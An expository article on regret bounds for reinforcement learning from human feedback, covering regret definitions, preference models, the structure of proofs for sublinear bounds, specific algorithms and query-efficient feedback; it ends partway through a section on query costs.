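# Sublinear regret in reinforcement learning from human feedback: what regret bounds do and do not tell us about safe learning

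## What regret measures and what human feedback supplies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score that a programmer wrote in advance. Developers use it to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. In the mathematical theory of learning, regret is the usual measure of what a learner loses while it is still learning. It is the total reward that some standard of good behaviour would have earned, minus the total the learner earned. A regret bound is a theorem that caps this loss. If the cap grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the bound is sublinear, and the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

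Such a theorem is attractive for safety because it covers the learner's behaviour during training as well as afterwards. The reassurance it offers depends on the standard of good behaviour and on how much the learner can learn from a human judgement.

### Policies, episodes and bandits

At each step, a reinforcement learner observes a state, such as the screen of a video game, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. This setup is called a Markov decision process. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Much of the regret theory for RLHF divides the interaction into episodes of H steps and defines the value V(π) of a policy π as its expected total reward over one episode. Each episode starts afresh, which is a strong assumption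 because it rules out traps, states from which the learner can never regain the lost reward.

With H = 1 the process reduces to a bandit, a name that comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a gambler who repeatedly chooses which of many machines to put the next coin in. The machine that has paid best so far may not be the best one, so the gambler has to spend some coins trying the others.

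In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some relevant information before each choice. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model this way, with the prompt as the state, the whole response as the action, and the model as the policy, since it assigns a probability to every response. The paper assumes that prompts are drawn from a fixed distribution, which leaves out conversations where one answer changes what the user asks next.

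### Regret and its comparator

Write π* for the best policy and π_t for the policy that the learner follows in round t, where a round is one episode. Over T rounds,

Regret(T) = Σ [V(π*) − V(π_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Suppose one slot machine pays 0.7 on average and another pays 0.5. A gambler who plays the worse machine in 30 of 100 plays has a regret of 30 × 0.2 = 6. The gambler cannot calculate this number while playing, because it depends on the averages the gambler is still trying to learn.

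The policy π* in the formula is the comparator, and a regret figure can't be interpreted without knowing which comparator was used. If two machines each pay 1 with probability one half, no choice between them is a mistake, so regret against the machine with the best expected payout is zero. After 10,000 plays, however, one machine will probably have paid more by luck, and regret against whichever machine did better averages about 28 for every possible strategy. For random rewards like these, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use the best machine in expectation, because luck alone can make regret in hindsight grow like √T. Other theorists use a human mentor as comparator, or the optimum of an objective that penalises straying from the starting model, which gives regularised regret.

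This definition of regret is hard to interpret when the environment reacts to the learner. It scores the comparator's actions using the rewards that the learner's history produced, even though the comparator's actions would have led to different rewards.

Suppose total regret is exactly √T. It is 10 at T = 100, 100 at T = 10,000 and 1,000 at T = 1,000,000, while the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. A learner that never improves and loses 0.1 every round also has a total regret of 10 at T = 100, but 100,000 at T = 1,000,000. Theorists write O(√T) for a quantity that stays below some constant multiple of √T, and Õ(√T) when they also ignore logarithmic factors.

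When regret grows as √T, the total still rises without limit, so the learner never quite stops making mistakes. The total also does not determine how the losses are spread across rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds could come from a shortfall of 0.001 in every round or from a thousand complete failures among 999,000 perfect rounds.

Bounds also differ in what they average over. A bound on expected regret gives no information about how far a single run may stray from the mean (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*). A high-probability bound holds in all but a stated fraction δ of runs. Bayesian regret also averages over a prior distribution of possible environments, so it can be small even if the learner does badly in a few of them.

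### Human feedback on language models

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. The best-documented early case for language models is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the text generator GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022).

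The InstructGPT team first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked alternative outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output a labeller would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm used 31,000 prompts and no human labels to adjust the language model so that its outputs scored highly on the reward model. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A popular later variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

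The reward model allows a small amount of human judgement to guide a great deal of training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which popularised the modern method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare clips of one or two seconds from simulated robot tasks and Atari games. People judged less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

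Regret theory studies a version of this process in which training and human judgement alternate. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, compares this online setting with the offline one. In the offline setting, the starting model generates all the responses, people compare them, and the learner fits a reward to that fixed log. The learner makes no decisions during data collection, so Kang judges it only on what it would do at the end. In the online setting, the current policy generates the responses for round t, a person compares them, and the learner refits the reward to all the comparisons so far. The updated policy then generates the responses for round t + 1. Because the learner makes decisions in every round, it makes sense to add up its shortfall over the rounds.

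When Christiano and colleagues gathered all comparisons at the beginning of training, instead of alternating between gathering comparisons and training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, the learner sometimes avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

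Developers of language models have only partly applied this lesson. A team can repeat the comparison and optimisation stages, but most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues used came from the models trained on demonstrations, and only some came from later policies. Many recent methods still optimise over fixed preference datasets, according to *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026). The drawback, according to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), is that the policy learns from responses it is unlikely to produce. Collecting fresh comparisons does not fully solve the problem. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that they cover only what the current policy generates, so good behaviour that the policy rarely tries can stay undiscovered. Many algorithms in regret theory explore deliberately for this reason.

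"Online" has two meanings here, which causes some confusion. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), it describes the ordinary pipeline, where a reward model fitted once to a fixed dataset scores fresh outputs without new human judgement. In regret theory, it means that people keep judging outputs. A regret bound for that setting does not carry over to a model trained once on a fixed dataset.

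### How much one comparison reveals

To learn rewards from comparisons, a theory needs some rule that connects them. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The general name for a function that turns a reward difference into a preference probability is a link function; Bradley-Terry uses the logistic one.

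A reward gap of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.73, while a gap of 0.1 gives 0.525, which is hard to distinguish from a coin toss. After n comparisons of the same pair, the 95% margin of error on the observed frequency is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n). Reducing it to 0.025, the difference between 0.525 and 0.5, takes about 1,500 comparisons. With that many, the test still detects the difference only about half the time, and detecting it four times in five takes about 3,100. The same margin-of-error calculation gives 18 comparisons for a gap of 1. The number needed grows roughly as one over the square of the gap.

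These numbers are large compared with the amount of feedback collected in practice. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, put the human feedback used to train InstructGPT at about 30,000 instances, enough to settle twenty pairs with a gap of 0.1 if the learner treated every pair separately. Learning is feasible only because a judgement about one pair also gives information about others. Xiong and colleagues make the common assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of d numerical features of the prompt and response. The learner then estimates d weights instead of a separate reward for every possible text.

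When the gap is very large, a comparison shows which output is better but hardly by how much. Gaps of 5 and 6, for example, give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998 that a person prefers the better output. The link constant κ, one over the smallest slope of the link function on the relevant range, measures how severe this problem is. The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their contractors, so their model included a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

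Comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) states formally that feedback depends on the reward only through differences. Regret is also a difference, so not knowing the constant doesn't affect a regret bound. But the constant may matter a lot for judging whether an answer is acceptable, because a learner can be sure which of two answers people prefer without any evidence that either is good enough.

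### Counting losses and counting queries

A query is one request for a human judgement, and the query complexity N is the number of queries in T rounds. A sublinear regret bound does not by itself limit N, so a learner can satisfy one while querying in every round, which means a million labels in a million rounds. A learner that never queries has N = 0 but will usually have linear regret. Wu and Sun let the learner decide in each round whether to query, and they bound both regret and the number of queries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) also treats them as separate quantities, whereas some earlier work subtracts a penalty for each query from the reward.

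Comparisons complicate the regret side too, since every comparison involves two outputs and authors differ on which of them to charge for. Wu and Sun charge for both:

Regret(T) = Σ [2V(π*) − V(π_t⁰) − V(π_t¹)],

where π_t⁰ and π_t¹ are the two policies that produce the outputs in round t. In their algorithm for linear models, π_t¹ is simply the learner's own policy from the round before, so it improves along with the learner, and charging for both roughly doubles the total.

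Ji and colleagues count only the first of two responses toward regret. For a prompt x_t and responses y_t¹ and y_t², their regret is the sum over rounds of r*(x_t) − r(x_t, y_t¹), where r*(x_t) is the highest reward available for that prompt. They reason that a user shown several candidate responses picks the preferable one, so only the selected response can cause a loss. Their algorithm draws y_t² uniformly at random from all possible responses. With ten possible responses, one of them best and the others at least 0.1 worse, a random draw loses at least 0.09 per round on average, or at least 900 over 10,000 rounds. Counting both responses would therefore make the regret linear in the number of rounds T, while their theorem gives a bound that does not grow with T.

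Strictly, their reason fits a slightly different measure. If the user always keeps the better response, the loss in a round is the smaller of the two losses, which the bandit literature calls weak regret. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, contrast it with strong regret, which is zero only when both options are the best one. They give an algorithm whose expected weak regret stays constant in T, while their bound for strong regret contains a log T term. The smaller loss can never exceed the loss on y_t¹, so Ji and colleagues' bound also covers weak regret.

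Kang's definition of regret excludes both of the outputs that people compare. The policy samples responses at random to gather feedback, but the regret counts only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. If the best response always beats the rest by a fixed margin, total regret under this definition stays bounded. This bound describes how good the learned reward is and leaves out the responses people had to look at while giving feedback.

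A chatbot's discarded draft may well do no harm, but a robot has to carry out both courses of action before anyone can compare them. Of these conventions, only Wu and Sun's counts all the damage in the robot's case.

### Where the subject comes from

Bandit problems go back to Thompson's 1933 work on choosing which treatment to give the next patient in a clinical trial. Robbins put the problem in its classical form in 1952. Hannan's 1957 work on repeated games began a separate line of research that grew into online learning, the study of learners that decide round by round, often with no assumption about how the rewards arise.

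Yue and Joachims introduced dueling bandits in 2009 for learners that can compare two options but never receive a score. The setting suits search engines, for example, where a user's clicks may show which of two results is better without scoring either. In the usual definition, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues set out, the loss from an option is the probability that the best option beats it, minus one half, and the regret in a round is the average loss of the two options compared. Regret is zero only when the learner compares the best option with itself, which provides no information. Wu and Sun adopted the practice of counting regret for both outputs from this literature.

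Preference-based reinforcement learning extends the duel from single choices to whole episodes. Xiong and colleagues trace the theory of its online form to papers from 2020 and 2021 on problems with few states, and the first results for large state spaces to 2022. According to Wu and Sun, the earlier algorithms with sublinear worst-case regret were computationally intractable even for a small, finite Markov decision process. Their own algorithm handles processes whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, and they present it as the first to combine sublinear worst-case regret with a feasible running time.

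## How a sublinear bound is proved from comparisons

The standard proof considers a learner that treats each option as being as good as the data plausibly allow. Such a learner can lose much in a round only if it is still uncertain about the outputs it shows. Each judgement reduces that uncertainty, so large losses cannot go on for long. The argument is easiest to follow for a bandit with a linear reward, where a person compares two responses to a prompt in every round.

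Each response y has a vector φ(y) of d features, and its reward is the weighted sum θ*·φ(y), where θ* is the vector of true weights. When the learner shows responses A and B, the link function takes as input their reward difference θ*·z, where z = φ(A) − φ(B). The formulas below assume the features are scaled so that z has length at most 1.

### Estimating the weights

The learner first fits the weights to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. Any candidate weights imply a probability for each answer the person gave, and the learner picks the weights, up to some maximum length B, that make the whole record of answers most probable. With the logistic link function, the logarithm of that probability is concave in the weights, so any local maximum is also a global one. Wu and Sun point out that standard optimisation methods can therefore find the best weights in polynomial time. With other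 link functions, the logarithm may not be concave.

The estimate θ̂ will be wrong, and the learner needs to know how wrong it could be in each direction. It keeps a d × d matrix

Σ = I + Σ_s z_s z_sᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over past comparisons s. The matrix is large in directions that people have compared often. The learner's uncertainty about a pair with feature difference z is

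w(z) = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

For a difference of length 1, this starts at 1. After n comparisons with that same difference it is at most 1/√(1+n).

The confidence set contains all weights θ for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂)) is at most β. It is an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂, narrower in directions where there are more comparisons. If β is of order κ√(d log T), the set contains the true weights in every round with high probability.

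That value of β comes from two facts. The first is that maximum likelihood guarantees that the squared errors in the predicted probabilities of the person's choices add up to at most about d log T over all past comparisons. There are roughly T to the power d meaningfully different weight vectors, and d log T is the logarithm of that number. The second is that the slope of the link function is at least 1/κ, so an error in the reward difference is at most κ times the error in probability. The squared reward errors therefore add up to at most about κ² d log T, and β is the square root of this bound. Wu and Sun have κ where this argument gives κ². Their proof squares the difference in probabilities but does not seem to square the slope.

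This step uses all three of the proof's assumptions about people. The features must be known, or there would be more than d numbers to estimate. The true reward must lie inside the model class, or there would be no θ* for the confidence set to contain. Preferences must stay fixed, so that judgements from round 10 and round 10,000 are evidence about the same weights. If the person's standards drift, the ellipsoid still shrinks, possibly around weights that no longer describe their preferences.

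### From uncertainty to regret

The learner now has to choose which pair to show. Like the gambler at the slot machines, it has to explore and can't rely on whatever looks best so far. Optimistic algorithms explore by scoring each option under the model in the confidence set that is most favourable to it.

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of this type for comparisons, generalising an idea from Saha, Pacchiano and Lee. The learner keeps every response that would be best under at least one θ in the confidence set. It then shows the pair of these responses with the largest uncertainty w.

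Suppose A is one of the two responses shown, and write y* for the truly best response. Some θ in the set makes A at least as good as y*, so θ·(φ(y*) − φ(A)) ≤ 0. Subtracting this from the true shortfall of A gives

θ*·(φ(y*) − φ(A)) ≤ (θ* − θ)·(φ(y*) − φ(A)) ≤ 2β w(φ(y*) − φ(A)).

The last inequality holds because θ and θ* both lie within β of the estimate. The best response y* is a candidate because the set contains θ*. The learner could therefore have shown y* with A, and it chose the pair it did because that pair was at least as uncertain. So the shortfall of A is at most 2βw_t, where w_t is the uncertainty about the pair shown. The same bound holds for the other response, so the regret of the round, which sums the two shortfalls, is at most 4βw_t.

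It remains to show that the uncertainties w_t cannot stay large. The elliptical potential lemma states that

w_1² + w_2² + … + w_T² ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

The proof tracks the determinant of Σ, which grows as the ellipsoid's volume shrinks. A comparison with uncertainty w_t multiplies the determinant by 1 + w_t². The determinant starts at 1, and after T comparisons it can't exceed (1 + T/d)^d, because each comparison adds at most 1 to the sum of the matrix's d eigenvalues. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of log(1 + w_t²) is at most d log(1 + T/d). Since w_t² is at most 1, it is at most twice log(1 + w_t²), and the lemma follows.

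With one feature and differences of length 1, the squared uncertainties are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about log T. With d features, there are d independent directions to learn about, and each has a similar series.

The lemma is purely geometric, so it holds for any sequence of prompts and pairs, even if an adversary picks them or the person answers at random. Human judgement affects the proof only through β.

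The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares:

Regret(T) ≤ 4β Σ w_t ≤ 4β √(2dT log(1 + T/d)).

With β of order κ√(d log T), the bound is Õ(κd√T). One factor of √d comes from the number of weights to estimate and the other from the number of directions to explore. The √T arises because errors shrink like 1/√t, the usual rate in statistical learning, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T.

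Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues (2023), who showed that for every algorithm there is some comparison problem on which its regret is of order √T.

### Four rounds with two features

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a question, each with two features, accuracy and brevity. Answer A has features (0.8, 0), answer B has (0, 0.6) and answer C has (0, 0). The true weights are 1 and 0.5, so the rewards are 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The learner knows the features but not the weights, and it considers any weight vector of length at most 2.

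The table gives the squared uncertainty about each pair at the start of each round. The learner shows the pair with the highest value.

| Round | A and B | A and C | B and C | Pair shown | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | A and B | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.30 | A and B | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.27 | A and C | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | A and B | 0.5 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person prefers A in round 1 with probability 0.62. If they do, the maximum-likelihood weights are (1.6, −1.2), which treat brevity as a fault when it is a merit. From one judgement, the learner can't tell whether the person liked A's accuracy or disliked B's brevity, so it works with the whole confidence set, which is still very wide. If the person then prefers B in round 2, the two judgements cancel out, and any weights that value A and B equally fit the record equally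 well.

By round 3, the learner is more uncertain about the pair A and C than about the pair A and B. Nobody has compared A with C, but the learner's uncertainty about that pair has fallen from 0.64 to 0.37 because A's accuracy also affected the comparisons between A and B.

The squared uncertainties of the pairs shown add up to 2.17, and the lemma's upper bound is 4.39 for four rounds with two features. Total regret is 2.3. Four judgements are far too few to rule out any answer, and C remains a candidate as long as the confidence set contains weights that are both zero or negative. Once only A is left, the learner pairs A with A, and regret stops growing.

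### Judging whole trajectories

A robot or a software agent takes many actions before anyone judges the result. When each episode has H steps, the person compares two trajectories, each a complete record of the states and actions in one episode. If the features of a trajectory are the sum of the features of its steps, the same method of fitting weights and the same potential lemma apply, with trajectories in place of responses.

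Comparisons of whole trajectories don't reveal the reward of each step. Wu and Sun give the example of a two-step trajectory with a total reward of 1, which could come from rewards of 1 and 0 or from two rewards of 0.5. The regret bound holds despite this ambiguity because regret depends only on totals, but the ambiguity matters for computation.

The learner must also learn how its actions change the environment. It can observe transitions without human help, so it uses the states it has visited to build a second confidence set, for the transition probabilities. In each round, it picks the policy with the highest value under any combination of reward and transition probabilities in the two sets. If the sets contain the true reward and transition probabilities, this optimistic value is at least the true value of the best policy, so the round's regret is at most the optimistic value minus the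 true value of the chosen policy. Kausik and colleagues give a general version of the proof for learners that receive scores.

They split this difference in two by first replacing the optimistic transitions with the true ones, and then doing the same for the reward. The size of each part depends on how uncertain the learner was about what it visited, and both parts add up to order √T. In their algorithm POR-UCRL, with S states, A actions and one judgement per episode, the transitions contribute a term of order S√(HA)·√T to the regret, and learning them needs no labels.

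### Why the earlier algorithms could not run

Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues (2022) and Saha, Pacchiano and Lee (2023) had already proved sublinear regret for trajectory comparisons, but Wu and Sun consider their algorithms intractable. The difficult step is the search for policies and reward models.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses dynamic programming to avoid searching through all policies. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. This works because the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. The uncertainty w about a pair of trajectories can't be divided into separate contributions from each step. It depends on the combined features of both trajectories over all their steps, so an action that adds uncertainty after one history may reduce it after another.

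Without dynamic programming, there are too many policies to search. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, a policy specifies an action for each of 100 combinations of state and step, so there are 2^100 policies, or about 10^30. Saha and colleagues' method keeps a list of policies that may still be optimal and searches it for the pair whose expected features differ most. Wu and Sun know of no efficient way to keep such a list or to search it. The other obstacle they describe is searching the set of reward models consistent with past trajectories, which takes time at least exponential in the episode length.

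### Random noise in place of optimism

Wu and Sun's algorithm for linear models, PR-LSVI, avoids these searches by drawing one random model each round. A round proceeds as follows.

1. The learner fits the reward weights to past comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to the weights, with a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹. The noise is therefore large in directions that comparisons have not covered.
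3. It works backwards from the last step, estimating future value by regression on past transitions and adding more noise. Where it has too little data about a state and action, it replaces the estimate with the highest value possible.
4. It computes the policy that is best under this noisy model.
5. It runs this policy and the policy from the round before, and may ask a person to compare the two trajectories.

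Dynamic programming works again because the learner adds the noise to the weights. Once it has drawn the weights, each step has a fixed reward, and these rewards add up over the episode. Comparisons of whole trajectories still determine Σ, which sets the shape of the noise.

The noisy model is optimistic when the advantage it estimates for the new policy over the previous one is at least as large as the true advantage of the best policy over the previous one. Wu and Sun prove that this happens with probability at least 0.025 in each round, which is often enough for the proof. The noise is about as large as the estimation error, so a draw at least one standard deviation in the right direction makes up for the error. A normal variable has a 0.159 chance of landing that far out, and this has to happen for both rewards and transitions, so the bound is 0.159 squared.

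In an optimistic round, the new policy's regret is at most its estimated advantage over the previous policy minus its true advantage. This difference is an estimation error for the pair of policies the learner runs, and the potential lemma bounds such errors. In the other rounds, the learner draws its noise from the same distribution, so the usual argument for randomised algorithms bounds their average regret by a constant times the error in an optimistic round. Being optimistic only once in forty rounds therefore increases the constant in the regret bound but doesn't change its growth rate in T.

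The previous policy is convenient to compare against because it improves along with the learner and because the learner chose it before drawing the current noise. That noise can therefore influence the choice of only one of the two policies being compared, and the proof of optimism depends on this.

Christiano and colleagues drew both trajectories from a single policy. Wu and Sun expect a mixture of newer and older policies to explore better, because a policy's trajectories become more alike as it becomes more deterministic, and comparing similar trajectories gives less information. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this experimentally.

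If the learner asks for a comparison often enough, the regret of PR-LSVI is of order √T, the best possible rate. The leading term is proportional to d³H^(5/2)√T. It grows much faster with d than the bound in the bandit proof, and Wu and Sun say that it may be possible to improve this dependence. For the Bradley-Terry model and a finite number of actions, all the steps take polynomial time.

### Rewards that are not linear

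In practice, reward models are neural networks, and a proof for them can't simply count d weights. The two factors of √d in the bandit bound measure different things, which suggests replacing them separately. One measures how many models the learner has to distinguish. For general classes of functions, theorists replace the d in that factor with the logarithm of a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given accuracy.

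The other factor measures how long the learner can keep encountering inputs about which its data are uninformative. The general version is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced. In its most common definition, for a class of functions and a tolerance ε, a new input x is dependent on earlier inputs x_1, …, x_n if any two functions in the class whose squared differences on those inputs add up to at most ε² also differ by at most ε at x. Otherwise x is independent, meaning that two functions can be close on all the earlier inputs and still differ by more than ε at x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it, at some tolerance no smaller than ε.

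The reward part of Kausik and colleagues' bound is of order √(d_E d_C T), where d_E is the eluder dimension and d_C is the logarithm of the covering number. For linear functions, d_E and d_C are both d up to logarithmic factors, which gives d√T again. The eluder dimension is about d in this case because a d-dimensional space has at most d independent directions.

Wu and Sun's algorithm for richer classes, PbTS, draws its model from a Bayesian posterior instead of adding noise to an estimate. They bound its Bayesian regret in terms of the eluder dimension of reward differences between trajectories. They have to use differences because comparisons may never reveal the reward of a single step. Their examples of classes with a small eluder dimension are linear functions, generalised linear models and functions in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (a family of smooth functions), but not deep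 networks.

The dimension can also be very large. Kausik and colleagues consider a combination lock with H digits and A options for each, where the learner finds out only at the end whether the whole combination was right. The eluder dimension is at least A^H − 2, and every algorithm has regret of order at least √(A^H T). For six digits with ten options each, this is 1,000√T. If opening the lock is worth 1, regret can never exceed T, and 1,000√T is larger than T until a million rounds have passed, so the bound is uninformative before then even though it is sublinear.

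If the lock instead clicks during the episode whenever the digits so far are right, the learner can find one digit at a time, even if the clicks are unreliable. Kausik and colleagues define a version of the dimension that measures how hard each step is once the learner has learned the steps before it. For the lock with clicks, this dimension is only A. They see the lock as a simplified model of tasks such as writing a proof with feedback on each step.

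Their main concern is that a person's state of mind changes while they judge a text. A reader may become confused or annoyed halfway through, which affects how they judge the rest. The reward then depends on the history as well as the current state. In one of their examples, the learner should take one action until a certain state appears and another action after that. A policy that considers only the current state and the step number can't remember whether that state has appeared. It loses at least a quarter of the maximum reward in every episode, so its regret is linear however much feedback it gets.

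### Turning scores into comparisons

Many algorithms have sublinear regret when they receive a score for each episode. One could try to reuse such an algorithm for comparisons by treating a pair of policies as one large policy and the person's preference as a score for the pair, then running the algorithm unchanged.

Kausik and colleagues prove that this fails unless all policies are equally good. The score of a pair (π, π') reflects V(π) − V(π'), which is highest when π is the best policy, π*, and π' is the worst, π_worst. An algorithm with sublinear regret on this score must therefore eventually play the best policy against the worst in almost every round, and a better algorithm reaches that point sooner. If people see both outputs, the loss per round approaches V(π*) − V(π_worst), and total regret is linear. In the example with three answers, the learner would end up showing A next to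 C and losing 0.8 each time.

Another simple approach is to compare every new policy with one fixed policy and treat the results as scores. This produces a good learner, since the fixed policy shifts all scores in the same way. But regret that counts both outputs grows linearly unless the fixed policy is already optimal. Kausik and colleagues argue that low regret on both outputs is the right aim when a deployed system shows users two answers, since users should be satisfied with either.

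Their own reduction keeps the score-based algorithm's method of building confidence sets but replaces its way of choosing policies, so it doesn't treat the algorithm as a black box. The new rule, taken from the bandit proof above, keeps the policies that could be best under some model in the sets and runs the pair whose difference in value is most uncertain. Because both policies could be optimal, the learner never runs a policy it knows to be bad just for comparison. Choosing the most uncertain pair also gives the learner information where it needs it most.

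The resulting regret has the same order as that of the score-based algorithm, because learning about differences between trajectories isn't much harder than learning about single trajectories. Kausik and colleagues prove that moving to differences raises the eluder dimension by a factor of at most nine, at half the tolerance. Applying the reduction to POR-UCRL gives regret of order √T. Choosing the pair still requires searching over pairs of policies, the same kind of search that made Saha and colleagues' algorithm impractical, so the result shows how much feedback is enough but doesn't provide a fast algorithm.

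### Learning without a reward model

All the algorithms so far estimate a reward function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) avoids this step, arguing that reward models overfit their data and are unreliable on outputs unlike those they were trained on. Its algorithm, BSAD, compares actions directly and works backwards through the episode.

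The algorithm starts at the last step of an episode, where it runs a dueling bandit in each state until one action has beaten all the others with enough confidence. Once it has settled every state at that step, it moves to the step before. It tries different actions there and follows each with the choices it has already settled on, so that any difference in outcome is due to the action being tested. A separate exploration rule steers the algorithm towards states it has rarely visited.

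Comparisons can mislead a learner that only counts how often each action wins. Zhang and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action whose reward is D with probability 1/D and less than 1 otherwise. If D = 10 and the smaller reward is 0.5, the risky action has an average reward of 1.45 but loses nine comparisons out of ten, so the learner will choose the safe action. A learner with a reward model can avoid this mistake because it estimates a reward for each outcome and then takes the average.

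BSAD asks a person to compare two batches of M trajectories and judge which is better on average. In the example, the risky action wins more than half the time once each batch contains at least seven trajectories. The general guarantee requires batches of order D²/Δ², where Δ is the sub-optimality gap. In the example, that is about 500 trajectories before constants. When Zhang and colleagues tested BSAD on a small problem with D = 10, batches of two and four trajectories led to the wrong policy.

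With S states and A actions, and with M of order D²/Δ², BSAD finds the best policy with probability 1 − δ after about

S A³ H³ D² log(1/δ) / (Δp)²

episodes, where p is the probability of reaching the least accessible state under the policy most likely to reach it. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a regret bound by setting δ = 1/T and following the chosen policy for the rest of the run. Exploration then takes a number of episodes proportional to log T. The chance of having chosen the wrong policy is about 1/T, so over T rounds this mistake adds only a constant to expected regret. Total regret grows like log T.

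The logarithmic bound is compatible with the √T lower bound because the lower bound allows the hard problem to depend on T. When Δ is around 1/√T, the factor 1/Δ² is about as large as T, so the logarithmic bound no longer usefully limits regret. For a fixed problem with a clear gap, log T eventually becomes far smaller than √T.

The logarithmic rate also depends on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the person always identifies the batch with the higher average reward, however small the difference. They suggest that comparing batches should be no harder than comparing single trajectories as long as the batches are not too large. At the batch size the guarantee requires in the example, the person would have to read about a thousand trajectories and correctly compare two averages to answer one query.

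## Deciding when to ask the human

The bandit proof above uses a human judgement in every round. To use fewer judgements, a learner needs a rule for when to ask. Deciding by coin toss works surprisingly well and provides a baseline for judging more elaborate rules.

### Asking at random

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, start with any learner whose regret over T rounds is at most R(T) when it gets feedback in every round. They convert it into a learner that asks for feedback about N times. In each round, the new learner acts as usual, then with probability N/T it asks for feedback and updates. Otherwise, it discards the round.

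To the learner, the rounds with heads look like an ordinary run of about N rounds, so its regret over them is at most about R(N). Because it acts before tossing the coin, its expected loss in a round is the same for heads and tails. The rounds with heads therefore contain, on average, a fraction N/T of the total regret, and

Regret(T) ≤ (T/N) R(N).

The number of heads varies from run to run, but this does no harm if R is concave, as √N and log N are.

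With R(N) = √N, the bound becomes T/√N. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 10,000 times uses 1% of the labels used by a learner that asks every time, but its regret bound is ten times as large, about 10,000 compared with 1,000. Here N is T^(2/3), where the regret bound equals the number of queries.

The idea comes from *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), which studies forecasters who see the right answer only when they ask for it. Plaut and colleagues say that the 2005 proof covers a single algorithm, while their own covers any algorithm with a concave bound.

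A better starting bound gives a better trade-off between queries and regret. Suppose the person's answer is the correct action, and some policy in the learner's class always predicts it. Plaut and colleagues show that N queries over T rounds then give regret of order (T/N) log N, multiplied by a measure of how rich the class is. Without that factor and the logarithm, 1,000 queries in a million rounds give a regret of about 1,000.

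Asking at random also protects the learner from unlucky timing. If it asked in every hundredth round, it would learn nothing about hard prompts that happened to arrive in between. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) fixes the number of queries by dividing the run into N equal blocks and asking at one random moment in each. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) describes a forecaster that adjusts its probability of asking as it learns. In simulations of 50,000 rounds, this forecaster collected labels in a small share of rounds and had slightly higher regret than one that collected every label.

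### When each question has a price

Some theorists put a price c on each query and add it to the regret. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the cost of a round is the reward the learner loses, plus c if it asks to see the reward. With random asking, the total is about

T/√N + cN.

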